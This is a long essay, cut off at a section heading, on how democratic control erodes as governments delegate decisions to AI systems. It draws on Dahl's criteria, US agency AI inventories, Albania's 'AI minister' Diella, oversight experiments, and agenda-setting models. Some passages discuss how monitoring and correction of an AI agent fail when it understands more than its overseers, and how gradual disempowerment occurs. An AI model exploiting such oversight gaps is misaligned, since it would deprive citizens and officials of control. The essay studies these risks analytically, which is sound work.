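# Which conditions of democratic control erode as decisions pass to AI systems

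## The criteria of democratic process and what it means to delegate a decision

Democratic control is the ability of a country's citizens to direct the decisions that bind them, to check how those decisions turn out, and to change them. Citizens of large countries have always delegated some of these decisions. They elect representatives, who keep ministers in office, and ministers rely on officials to do most of the government's daily work. Governments now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort public comments, draft rules and judge individual claims, and citizens ask these systems about politics. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI already helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies.

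It is hard to tell when handing decisions to software weakens a democracy. Ministries may do it one decision at a time while elections go on, and each step may be lawful and even sensible. Any resulting loss of control is therefore harder to date than a coup or a cancelled election, which observers can usually agree happened.

Judging such a case requires a standard that does not depend on dramatic events. Robert Dahl (1915–2014), an American political theorist at Yale, developed one over several decades.

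### Five criteria

Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, begins with an association whose members must write a constitution on the single premise that all of them are equally qualified to take part in its decisions. He derives five criteria that a decision process must meet to respect that premise. Dahl (1989) had already set them out in *Democracy and its critics*, at greater length and with stricter wording in places. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, quote the 1989 wording in full and use the criteria to assess forums in which randomly chosen citizens discuss policy.

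Effective participation means that citizens have an adequate and equal opportunity to make their views known before a decision is made. Dahl's reason is that people who get more chances to speak are more likely to see their policies adopted. In the extreme case, a tiny minority that controls the discussion controls the result. If a council takes comments on a bus route only at a weekday morning hearing, everyone is allowed to comment, but mostly retired people and lobbyists are able to attend.

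Voting equality requires that each citizen's choice weigh the same. In 1989 Dahl specified that this must hold "at the decisive stage", where equal votes alone settle the matter. He argues that if all members are equally qualified, there is no ground for giving more votes to those who own more property. The stage matters because members can vote equally without making the final decision. If a sports club lets every member vote on a new ground, but the treasurer then picks the cheapest of the top three, the equal votes only narrow the options and the club doesn't meet the criterion.

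The third criterion, enlightened understanding, requires that each citizen have adequate and equal opportunities to find out, in the time available, which choice would serve their interests. Dahl argues that citizens can be presumed competent only if they have had the chance to learn about the question through inquiry and discussion. A town that votes on selling its waterworks in May and publishes the cost estimate in June has denied its voters that chance. The criterion is not violated when a voter has the estimate but doesn't read it, because it requires only the opportunity to learn.

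Control of the agenda means that citizens alone decide which matters come up for decision, and how. In Dahl's example, the richest members of the association accept free discussion, equal votes and full information, but ask that meetings consider only items put forward by an executive committee, and that only the largest property holders may sit on that committee. The first three criteria would still be met, but they would be worth nothing. Real cases are milder. When British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to review its electoral system, the assembly could recommend any replacement that kept the legislature at 79 seats. O'Flynn and Sood point out that this ruled out systems that need more seats to work well, one of which might have provided the local representation that most assembly members seemed to want.

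Inclusion, the last of the five criteria, determines who the citizens are. Everyone subject to the laws belongs to the deciding body, except children, people passing through and people shown to be incapable of caring for themselves. Dahl argues from history that those who govern do not adequately protect adults who have no voice, and he thinks the case is overwhelming. He cites John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether anyone in Parliament ever looked at an issue with a working man's eyes. The boundary is still hard to draw in everyday cases. Organisers of a forum on school reform in Northern Ireland, for example, invited only parents of school-age children, which left out people about to become parents and everybody else who pays for schools.

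No state has ever fully met these criteria, and Dahl expects that none will. He offers them as a standard for measuring states, so in practice it matters whether a country is moving towards them or away from them. The criteria apply to the process as a whole, so not every part of a government has to satisfy all five. O'Flynn and Sood make this allowance for citizens' forums, whose participants do not take the binding vote, and it applies equally to a program that summarises letters to a ministry.

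### Polyarchy

An association of fifty people can satisfy the criteria by meeting in a hall, but a country needs permanent institutions. Dahl called a country with these institutions a polyarchy, from the Greek for "rule by many", a term he and a colleague introduced in 1953. His 1998 list has six institutions, while his 1989 list has seven because it counts the right to vote and the right to stand for office separately. He also stated which criteria each institution serves.

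| Institution | What it involves | Criteria it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Constitutional control over policy lies with people whom citizens elect | Effective participation, control of the agenda |
| Free, fair and frequent elections | Little coercion, regular contests | Voting equality, control of the agenda |
| Freedom of expression | Citizens may criticise officials, government and the social order without severe punishment | Effective participation, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda |
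| Alternative sources of information | Sources exist that neither the government nor any single group controls | Effective participation, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda |
| Freedom of association | Citizens may form independent parties and interest groups | Effective participation, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda |
| Inclusive citizenship | No adult permanent resident subject to the laws lacks these rights | Inclusion |

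In the table, control of the agenda depends on five of the six institutions, while voting equality depends only on elections. Dahl says that the institutions take a country a long way toward the criteria, "even if not all the way". A country could therefore keep all six institutions and still meet the criteria less fully if decisions moved somewhere the institutions do not reach.

### The chain of delegation

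Dahl uses arithmetic to explain why citizens must delegate decisions. If each of 10,000 citizens spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would last 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour working days. Representatives don't have time to hear everyone either. When he wrote, an American member of Congress had more than 400,000 adult citizens in the district, and meeting each for ten minutes would have filled every day for over twenty years. He concludes that the more citizens a democracy has, the less they can decide directly and the more authority they must delegate to others.

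Voters delegate decisions in stages. For a disability benefit in a parliamentary country, voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes the benefit law and keeps a minister in office, the minister issues guidance, and an official applies it to one person's claim. Accountability runs back along this chain of delegation. The official answers to the minister, the minister to the legislature, and the legislature to the voters. At each link, a principal, who is ultimately in charge, gives a task to an agent. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?* uses the standard term, "agency slack", for the risk that the agent goes its own way.

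People have long objected to legislatures delegating decisions to agencies. McCubbins recounts that Thomas Jefferson's followers wanted Congress to write concrete, specific statutes because they thought an official with wide latitude to interpret the law is in effect making it. Their view lost out in practice once the federal government began to regulate railroads in the late 1880s, but the problem they saw is real. Carpenter (2025) describes two drawbacks of delegation. A legislature that delegates gains the agency's expertise but also takes on its preferences, and it moves the question out of the legislature, where the agenda is more open. Dahl calls bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites the "dark side" of representative government.

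He nonetheless considers it compatible with democracy, because elections force those elites to watch public opinion and because they check one another. Following the political theorist Josiah Ober, van Buuren holds in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that delegation is democratic so long as citizens can remove their representatives, can choose between candidates who really differ, and know enough to judge them. These conditions don't rule out using a machine at the lower end of the chain of delegation. A tax office that calculates bills with software stays under control, but only as long as the people above it can learn what the software does, change it and answer for the results.

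### Delegating control and alienating it

Dahl's theory needs a further distinction between delegating control of the agenda and alienating it. Citizens who delegate a decision can still direct it, check it and take it back, whereas citizens who alienate control cannot in practice reverse the handover. Delegation fits the agenda criterion because the criterion gives citizens alone the choice of which questions to decide, without obliging them to decide every one. Dahl adds that policies must remain open to change whenever the members wish. In his comparison, a patient may sensibly follow a doctor's advice every time without giving the doctor the power to decide whether treatment goes ahead.

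Delegating a decision and losing control of it can look alike from outside, and one can turn into the other without any vote or statute to mark the change. A ministry might let go the staff who knew how to assess claims, leaving its working rules only inside a supplier's system. The minister would still have the legal right to cancel the contract, but that right is weak evidence of delegation. Whether it is still delegation depends on whether anyone could process claims once the contract ended.

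In nuclear-armed democracies, an elected leader typically holds the power to launch nuclear weapons. Voters can revoke that authority by removing the leader at the next election, but they cannot undo a launch. Van Buuren argues that citizens have no way to reverse the decision because nuclear war is so fast and so few people can start one, and concludes that such weapons are incompatible with democracy, although governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is. Delegation therefore raises the questions of whether citizens can recover the authority and whether they can undo what someone did with it.

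According to the same study, the usual argument for leaving the launch to one person, that there is no time for anything else, holds at most for retaliation against missiles already in flight. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Governments that cite speed as the reason to let an AI system act alone can likewise be asked which decisions are really urgent.

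### Rule by those who know best

Some people would find alienation acceptable, provided control passed to the right people, whom Plato called guardians. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, finds the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as vanguard, and he treats it elsewhere as democracy's chief rival. Its defenders can grant that everyone's interests count equally, but they deny that ordinary people are competent to work out how to serve those interests. They can argue that passengers do not vote on how to land an aircraft, that adults often misjudge what is good for them, and that governing a country is harder than flying and so should not be an exception.

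Dahl tested his answer on nuclear weapons policy, his opponents' strongest case for rule by guardians. Few policies are as complex, and none could harm so many people. As early as 1953, he had written that democratic processes plainly did not work well for atomic energy policy (Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

Dahl replies that the guardians would have to judge whether nuclear war is ever justifiable, whether threatening it as a deterrent is permissible, when to use the weapons, what to target, and when surrender would be better. Technical knowledge is relevant to all of these questions but does not settle any of them. Even the choice of targets, which looks the most technical, requires someone to decide whether the resulting deaths are acceptable. In a war game that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, the players picked only military targets, yet the simulated attacks killed between 10 and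 15 million people. Dahl sees no reason to think the small circle of nuclear decision-makers is better qualified than other people to make such judgements, and he suspects that their specialism may dull their moral sense.

*On Democracy* adds further objections to rule by guardians. Almost every policy trades one good against another, such as wilderness against jobs or the interests of the old against those of the young, and evidence alone cannot settle how much of one to give up for the other. Even when people agree on a goal, they are usually unsure how to reach it. Trusting a doctor with a private decision also differs from trusting guardians with public decisions that the state will enforce with prison. Guardians would have to be incorruptible as well as wise, and history suggests that they would abuse their position within a few years or generations. Nobody has explained convincingly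 who would choose the first guardians or remove the bad ones.

Some of these replies apply to machines better than others. An AI system that forecast the effects of policies better than any ministry would weaken the point about uncertain means. The point about corruption rests on human ambition and greed. Software may lack these, but the people who own and configure it have them, and someone would still need to show that the software's aims match the public's. The argument from trade-offs looks strongest, because even a perfect forecast of what a new road will do to a valley doesn't settle whether to build it.

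### Four things an AI system may do in a decision

Much of the dispute depends on what a government has handed over. An AI system may inform a decision, draft the options, recommend one of them, or decide. Suppose a city must cut its bus budget by a tenth. The system informs the council when it reports how many people ride each route. It drafts the options when it produces three plans for councillors to choose from, and it recommends when it advises them to adopt one of those plans. It decides when its new timetable takes effect unless somebody steps in.

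Each role strains a different criterion. Bad information damages enlightened understanding. Drafting affects the agenda, because the council cannot choose a plan it never receives. A system that recommends acts close to the decisive stage, and one that decides takes over that stage, so equal votes cast earlier may no longer settle the matter.

The four roles do not form a scale of danger. A program that decides parking permits under a tight published rule has less power over a city than one that writes every option its council sees. A system's role in practice may also differ from its legal role. If officials accept every recommendation, the system has what scholars call effective authority, regardless of who is legally responsible for the decision.

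### Two rival standards

Some political scientists would require far less than the five criteria. On the institutional view, a country is a democracy if parties compete for office in real elections and the losers hand over power peacefully. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) quotes Joseph Schumpeter's classic 1942 definition of democracy as an arrangement in which individuals acquire the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". On this view, citizens are free to choose how much they take part between elections.

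This view has much in its favor. Observers can check whether a country meets its standard, it separates the regimes that people most need to tell apart, and it allows for citizens who prefer their families and hobbies to politics. Dahl came close to it in the 1950s, when he thought that democracies ran tolerably well on low participation and even feared that drawing more people in would empower those with authoritarian leanings. Someone who holds this view can be unconcerned about a ministry full of AI systems, because voters who dislike the result can elect a government that switches the systems off.

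The rival view is that participation and self-rule are valuable in themselves, and that this value can gradually be lost even while elections continue. Mill imagined a despot who governs perfectly for the good of all and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regime?" By 1980 Dahl was arguing similarly that a people under guardians has little chance to develop a sense of responsibility for what it does collectively, and that autonomy includes the freedom to err.

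Krouse saw that Dahl had not fully justified this conclusion. If participation is only a means of getting people what they want, then a procedure that does so more competently and with less effort is preferable, and Dahl's stated principles would favour expert rule wherever it was available. Only someone who values self-government apart from its results can reject expert rule in that case. This mattered little in practice in 1982 because, as Dahl had remarked, "philosopher-kings are hard to come by". Now that AI systems handle some public tasks better than officials do, the question has become practical, and reasonable people disagree about the answer.

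The two camps disagree less about alienation than about participation. Electing a new government is of limited use if its ministers cannot change what the government does, so even a follower of Schumpeter has reason to ask whether delegated decisions can still be taken back. The camps disagree more about a country that could take its decisions back but never tries to.

An assessment of a particular country can therefore begin without settling the dispute. The first step is to find out which decisions AI systems have taken on and in which of the four roles, because every later judgement depends on that. The second is to test each criterion in turn. The third is to check whether people subject to wrong decisions get them corrected, which shows whether accountability still runs back up the chain. The fourth is to examine whether the state still needs its citizens' work and cooperation. The worry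 that it will stop needing them is behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces them in many small steps. The democracy indices, which score countries from expert judgements and recorded facts, come last, because only someone who already knows what has changed can tell whether a steady score is good news.

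## Finding out how much of a decision an AI system makes

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, analyses the gap between formal authority, the legal right to decide, and effective authority, actual control over the outcome. In the paper's model, effective authority, which it calls real authority, depends on who has the information.

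In the model, a boss and a subordinate must pick one of several projects, some of them disastrous. The boss holds the formal authority. If she has studied the projects, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has studied them, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly is dangerous and his favourite may well suit her too. Let *B* be her gain from her best project, *e* the chance that the subordinate knows the projects, and *α* the chance that his favourite is also hers. Her expected gain without studying the projects is *αeB*, so studying them is worth *B*(1 − *αe*) to her. That is all of *B* if the subordinate knows nothing about the projects, but only about a tenth of *B* if *e* and *α* are both 0.95.

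An AI system can take the subordinate's place. As it becomes more reliable, officials have good reason to check it less, and it gains effective authority even though nobody has changed their duties. Checking less becomes dangerous if the system later gets worse, or if its errors affect people whose complaints never reach the officials.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to trace where authority goes as software takes over decisions. A street-level official meets the applicant and uses judgement. A screen-level official types the facts into a form, and software guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides ordinary cases without an official, and discretion passes to its designers, including the lawyers who turn statutes into code. An assessor can count how often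 screen-level officials overrule the software. In a system-level office, no official sees a recommendation before it takes effect, so the assessor has to find out who can change the software's rules and how long a change takes.

### What public inventories record

The assessor first needs a list of the systems in use, and the United States publishes one of the longest. Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects descriptions of the AI uses that federal agencies are developing, testing or running. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, but published accounts disagree on how many agencies it covers and how much it grew in a year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and growth of 105 per cent, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives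 41 agencies and 69 per cent, and HKS Student Policy Review's *The Silent Algorithm* gives 57 agencies. The growth figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024.

The total number of reported uses is a poor measure of delegation. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies had deployed only 1,040 of them, and another 1,479 were still being developed or purchased. NASA went from 18 entries to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the agency's spokeswoman attributed the increase to new reporting rules and said there had been no major change in its use of AI.

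The list also has large gaps. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not contribute to it, and Brookings notes that it omits whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, has deployed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial software collectively, by certifying that they exist, unless a use counts as high-impact. The twenty include sorting incoming email, summarising long reports and writing first drafts of briefings. In these uses AI informs officials or drafts for them, so it may shape what a minister reads, but the public learns only that the uses happen somewhere in the agency.

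For each use that agencies describe individually, OMB asks about the problem to be solved, the system's outputs, the supplier and the data. It doesn't ask how many decisions the system is involved in, how often it is wrong, or how often staff overrule it. An assessor can therefore use the inventory to find systems to examine, but can't tell from it whether staff or the system makes the decisions.

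How much of a decision the AI makes affects how the inventory classifies a use. A use counts as high-impact, and needs extra safeguards, if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies put 445 uses in this class and another 110 in a class for uses that seem high-impact but, in the agency's judgement, are not. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

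That reason is a claim about effective authority, and agencies can make it without measuring anything. Some of the relabelled tools help FBI field offices triage threats. If staff read reports in the order such a tool suggests and never reach the bottom of the pile, the tool has determined what happens to the last reports, even if the agency sincerely describes it as an aid. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more harmless systems, but the extra paperwork seems better than overlooking a system that ranks people.

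Agencies have also filled in such lists badly. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for 2022. In the 2025 edition, more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. Nobody outside an agency can confirm a safeguard whose field is blank, though the agency may have applied it.

### Albania's AI minister

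In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system that had until then been a chatbot on the state's online services portal, as a cabinet minister in charge of all public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". However, formal authority did not pass to Diella. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

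Effective authority does not seem to have passed to Diella either. Five months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu 2026) described Diella as technically still a chatbot and cited an IT expert who said there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) concluded from public information and her own enquiries that the government would buy a different AI system for procurement. She called the announcement close to public relations. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said in November 2026 that work on a new electronic procurement system was about to begin and that Diella was "being prepared" for it. He added that humans would still make the decisions.

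By contrast, Charter97 (2026) cites a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis that credits Diella with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that construction of the system had not started eleven months later, and Charter97's summary of the analysis includes no measurements.

Rama's November plan deserves more attention than Diella's title. He said Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the spending ceilings and the method of evaluating bids. A specification can be so narrow that only one firm meets it. If Diella ends up writing the specifications, the officials who sign the contracts could keep all their formal powers but have little left to decide.

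It also matters who runs the software. Diella comes from the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), and prosecutors accuse the agency's leaders of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group in return for kickbacks. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but indicted nobody, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The allegations weaken Rama's promise of tenders free from corruption, but they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August it had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. An assessor would want to know who can change the system's criteria and whether an outside auditor can see each change.

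### Experiments on human oversight

Governments usually respond to worries about the power of machines by requiring an official to review the system's output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the requirement makes faulty systems seem acceptable because they look supervised. He proposes that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they deploy a system.

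Part of his case rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The evidence from public administration is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed either adviser more readily when the advice fitted a group stereotype, which the paper calls selective adherence. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. That experiment took place soon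 after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials alert to discrimination.

These results count against the idea that people trust machines blindly because they are machines. But they don't show that human oversight works, because the experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, and an official who defers equally to both can still let most errors through. Selective adherence adds the risk that the errors officials miss fall mostly on groups they already suspect.

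A trial with a language model tested more directly whether people catch an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with a model's advice. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The sample was small and the cases were on paper, but the errors lowered scores even among doctors trained to evaluate AI output. A benefits official with a long queue may have less time per case than they did.

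### Override rates and planted errors

The easiest figure for a ministry to produce is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials change. Suppose an AI system makes recommendations on 10,000 benefit claims a month and officials change 150, a rate of 1.5 per cent. That rate is almost meaningless on its own, because officials may be approving recommendations with little scrutiny, or the system may be so accurate that few need changing.

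The ministry can settle the matter with two more measurements. First, experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the system's recommendations. Suppose this shows that the system is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, or 800 a month. Second, the ministry plants errors by taking old claims whose right answer is certain and attaching a wrong recommendation to each. It mixes these into the normal queue without telling the officials which they are, and removes them before any letter goes out. Suppose it plants 200 and the officials catch 30, or 15 per cent.

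If they catch real errors at the same rate, they correct about 120 of the 800 each month and leave 680 uncorrected. Since they made 150 changes, the other 30 must have turned correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The office therefore ends the month with 710 wrong decisions, only 90 fewer than the 800 it would have had without review.

The table compares this office with two invented ones. In the second, the system is far more accurate and the officials are alert. In the third, officials use the same flawed system as the first office but change 15 per cent of its recommendations at random, perhaps because a manager has set a quota for overrides.

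| Per 10,000 cases | Example office | Accurate system, alert officials | Flawed system, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 800 | 50 | 800 |
| Recommendations changed | 150 | 45 | 1,500 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 0.45% | 15% |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 45 | 120 |
| Errors left standing | 680 | 5 | 680 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 30 | 0 | 1,380 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 710 | 5 | 2,060 |

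The office with the lowest override rate has the best oversight, and the one with the highest does the most damage. A low rate is therefore not a sign of poor oversight when the system is accurate and officials catch most of its errors. A government that set a minimum override rate would encourage its staff to act like the third office.

Tests with planted errors have weaknesses. With 200 planted errors, a measured rate of 15 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 21 per cent. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the test will overstate how well officials catch errors. Staff who learn that a test is under way will also read more carefully until it ends. Selective adherence is a reason to spread the planted errors across different groups of claimants and compare the catch rates.

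The blind sample also shows how much the system changes outcomes. If officials working alone would decide 1,200 of the 10,000 claims differently from the system, but they overrule it only 150 times, then at least 1,050 claims end differently because of its recommendations. That is a direct estimate of the system's effective authority. The system may be right in most of those cases, so the estimate isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong. But "an official decides" is a poor description of how the office works, and the public should hold whoever configures the system to account for those 1,050 results.

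### Whether anyone could take the decision back

A ministry can resume work it has delegated only if it still has people who can do the job, can leave its supplier, and has a fallback that can handle the full volume of work.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

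A fall of six points within months is large, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused it. The doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have changed. A possible sign of this is that even the later examinations with AI found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Applying the result to a ministry is a bigger leap still, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a perceptual skill that may fade quickly, whereas knowledge of benefit law might last for years. The slower danger for a ministry is that it stops training new caseworkers and the old ones retire. The Polish study does little more than make loss of skill in public offices plausible enough to test for.

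A test of individual skill would miss some losses. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, uses the term "capacity dissolution" for an institution's loss of the ability to explain, contest or rebuild work that it has delegated. This can happen while specialists keep their skills and the results look better than ever, because each successful handover removes an occasion to practise judgement. The argument is conceptual, without measurements, but it suggests checking whether a ministry's staff can give a claimant the reasons for a decision in their own words, and whether anyone there could redesign the procedure.

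Dependence on suppliers is easier to document. According to Brookings, contractors had a part in 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which American agencies disclosed where the system came from. From the start of 2025, the government hired little expertise of its own, advertising only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required knowledge of AI. Using contractors does not prove dependence, since a well-written contract can give the agency the data, the documentation and the right to change supplier. But an agency is poorly placed to use those rights if none of its staff understand the system.

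A political dispute has already forced some agencies to find out how easily they can replace an AI supplier. Government Executive reports that the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using software from the AI company Anthropic after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The inventory had listed Anthropic's model Claude 25 times. An agency that replaced Claude with another company's model within weeks was not locked in to Anthropic, but it might still be unable to do the work without any AI.

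Only a drill can show whether a ministry can still do the work without the system. The ministry could switch the system off for a week in one region, process the claims by hand, and record how long they take, how many are wrong and how large the backlog grows. Hospitals and airlines rehearse failures in much the same way. In the United States, OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly, but a plan is weaker evidence than a week's backlog figures. By AI Analytics' count, 37 of the 445 high-impact uses report an established fail-safe and 317 leave the field blank, although many of those 317 are not yet running and need not answer.

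Failing the drill can be acceptable. No tax authority could go back to ledgers, and few citizens would want it to. If people can no longer take over the work, control depends on being able to replace or correct the software, and an assessor should demand stronger evidence that this is possible.

### When the agent understands more than its principal

All of these tests assume that somebody can recognise a wrong answer. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of delegation have always relied on this assumption without stating it. Legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and withdraw their powers. If the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent, monitoring breaks down. Accountability, the power to contest a decision and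 the power to shut the system down then fail too, because each depends on someone noticing that something is wrong.

Rost's argument is theoretical and concerns a superintelligent authority rather than benefits software, but a milder version applies sooner. Officials who cannot follow a fraud model's reasoning can still audit its results, just as a patient can judge a surgeon by how other patients fared. Such audits work as long as results appear quickly and people agree on what counts as a good one, but they work badly for a pension reform whose effects take thirty years to show.

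The main reply is that the principal can have AI help too. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a form of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read, while two language models that had read it argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people who answered without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find faults in computer code, including faults that people had inserted on purpose. It caught more faults than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported faults that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model made fewer such false reports than the model alone.

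These experiments weaken the claim that a less informed principal must be helpless. They do not refute Rost, because the judges lacked a text they could have understood, and the researchers knew the right answers all along. If a ministry's checking tool came from the same supplier as the system under review, the two might also miss the same errors. The ministry can test for this by planting errors and comparing which ones each of them misses. But planting errors works only in cases with a right answer, as a claim for disability benefit usually has. A choice among three plans for cutting a city's bus service has no right answer, so the council cannot use this method to learn how far the drafter of the plans has made the choice for it.

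## Control of the agenda when AI drafts the options

Whoever drafts the three bus plans a council may choose from has already ruled out all the others. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this kind of influence a subject of political science in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Researchers of the time, including Dahl, studied power by recording who got their way in disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also exercise power when they keep a dispute from arising. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent when the moment comes, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. A researcher who relied on the minutes would find no conflict, and therefore no exercise of power.

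Critics answered that nobody can study a decision that never happened. AI drafting makes this problem somewhat easier, because an assessor can ask people who haven't seen the system's draft which options they would propose, then compare their answers with the draft.

### The power of a proposer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much a proposer can gain. In a typical case, a school board puts a budget to local voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already set by law.

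The same model fits a legislature voting on a pollution limit. Every possible limit is a point on a line from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the strictest). Each legislator has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on the lenient side as on the strict side, prefers 50. If nobody may amend it, a draft at *x* passes when it is at least as close to 50 as the present policy *q* is (|*x* − 50| ≤ |*q* − 50|).

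Suppose the current policy is 20 and the median legislator wants 50. Any draft up to 80 passes, so a drafter who would like 90 submits 80. The new policy is as far from what the median legislator wants as the old one was, but on the other side. If the current policy is 40, only drafts up to 60 pass. The drafter therefore has the most power when the existing law is furthest from what the median legislator wants, because legislators will accept a wider range of drafts to replace it.

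Free amendment would take this power away if amending took no effort, since a majority could move any draft to 50. But someone has to read the draft, notice what is wrong with it and write something better. If avoiding that work is worth 10 points of policy to the median legislator, she will leave alone any draft between 40 and 60.

| Present policy | Drafter's favourite | Result without amendment | Result if amending costs 10 points | Result with free amendment |
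|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the drafter prefers the present policy to every draft that could pass, so it submits nothing. The right to amend doesn't help legislators in this case because there is no draft to amend. They can get a vote only by starting their own draft.

A drafter who prefers 58 gets 58 unless the draft is easy to amend. The result doesn't depend on the drafter's intent, so a language model whose drafts tend to land at 58 has the same effect as an official who is secretly working for 58. Random errors weaken control less than a consistent bias does. If half of a system's drafts land at 42 and half at 58, the resulting laws scatter around what the median legislator wants. If all of them land at 58, the whole body of law moves eight points away from that position,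 even though no single draft looks bad enough to reject.

### Measuring how deeply people amend

An assessor should find out how often people amend the AI's drafts and how much those amendments change what a rule does, for example by altering its threshold, its exemptions, its starting date or the people it covers. A minister who changes only a rule's numerical limit has changed the rule more than staff who rewrite 3,000 words of explanation but keep the same limit.

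A low amendment rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. A human drafter who expects the majority to amend will often write the version it prefers from the start, and a well-instructed system may do the same. A blind sample also helps here. For some rules, an experienced team writes down its own options and preferred version before it sees the machine's. If, on a common scale, the team's versions average 50, the machine's 58 and the final rules 57, amendment has removed one point of an eight-point gap.

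Unlike planted errors, this comparison works even for choices that have no right answer. It shows whether the team's or the machine's version became the rule, but not which version was right.

### Whether AI drafts lean

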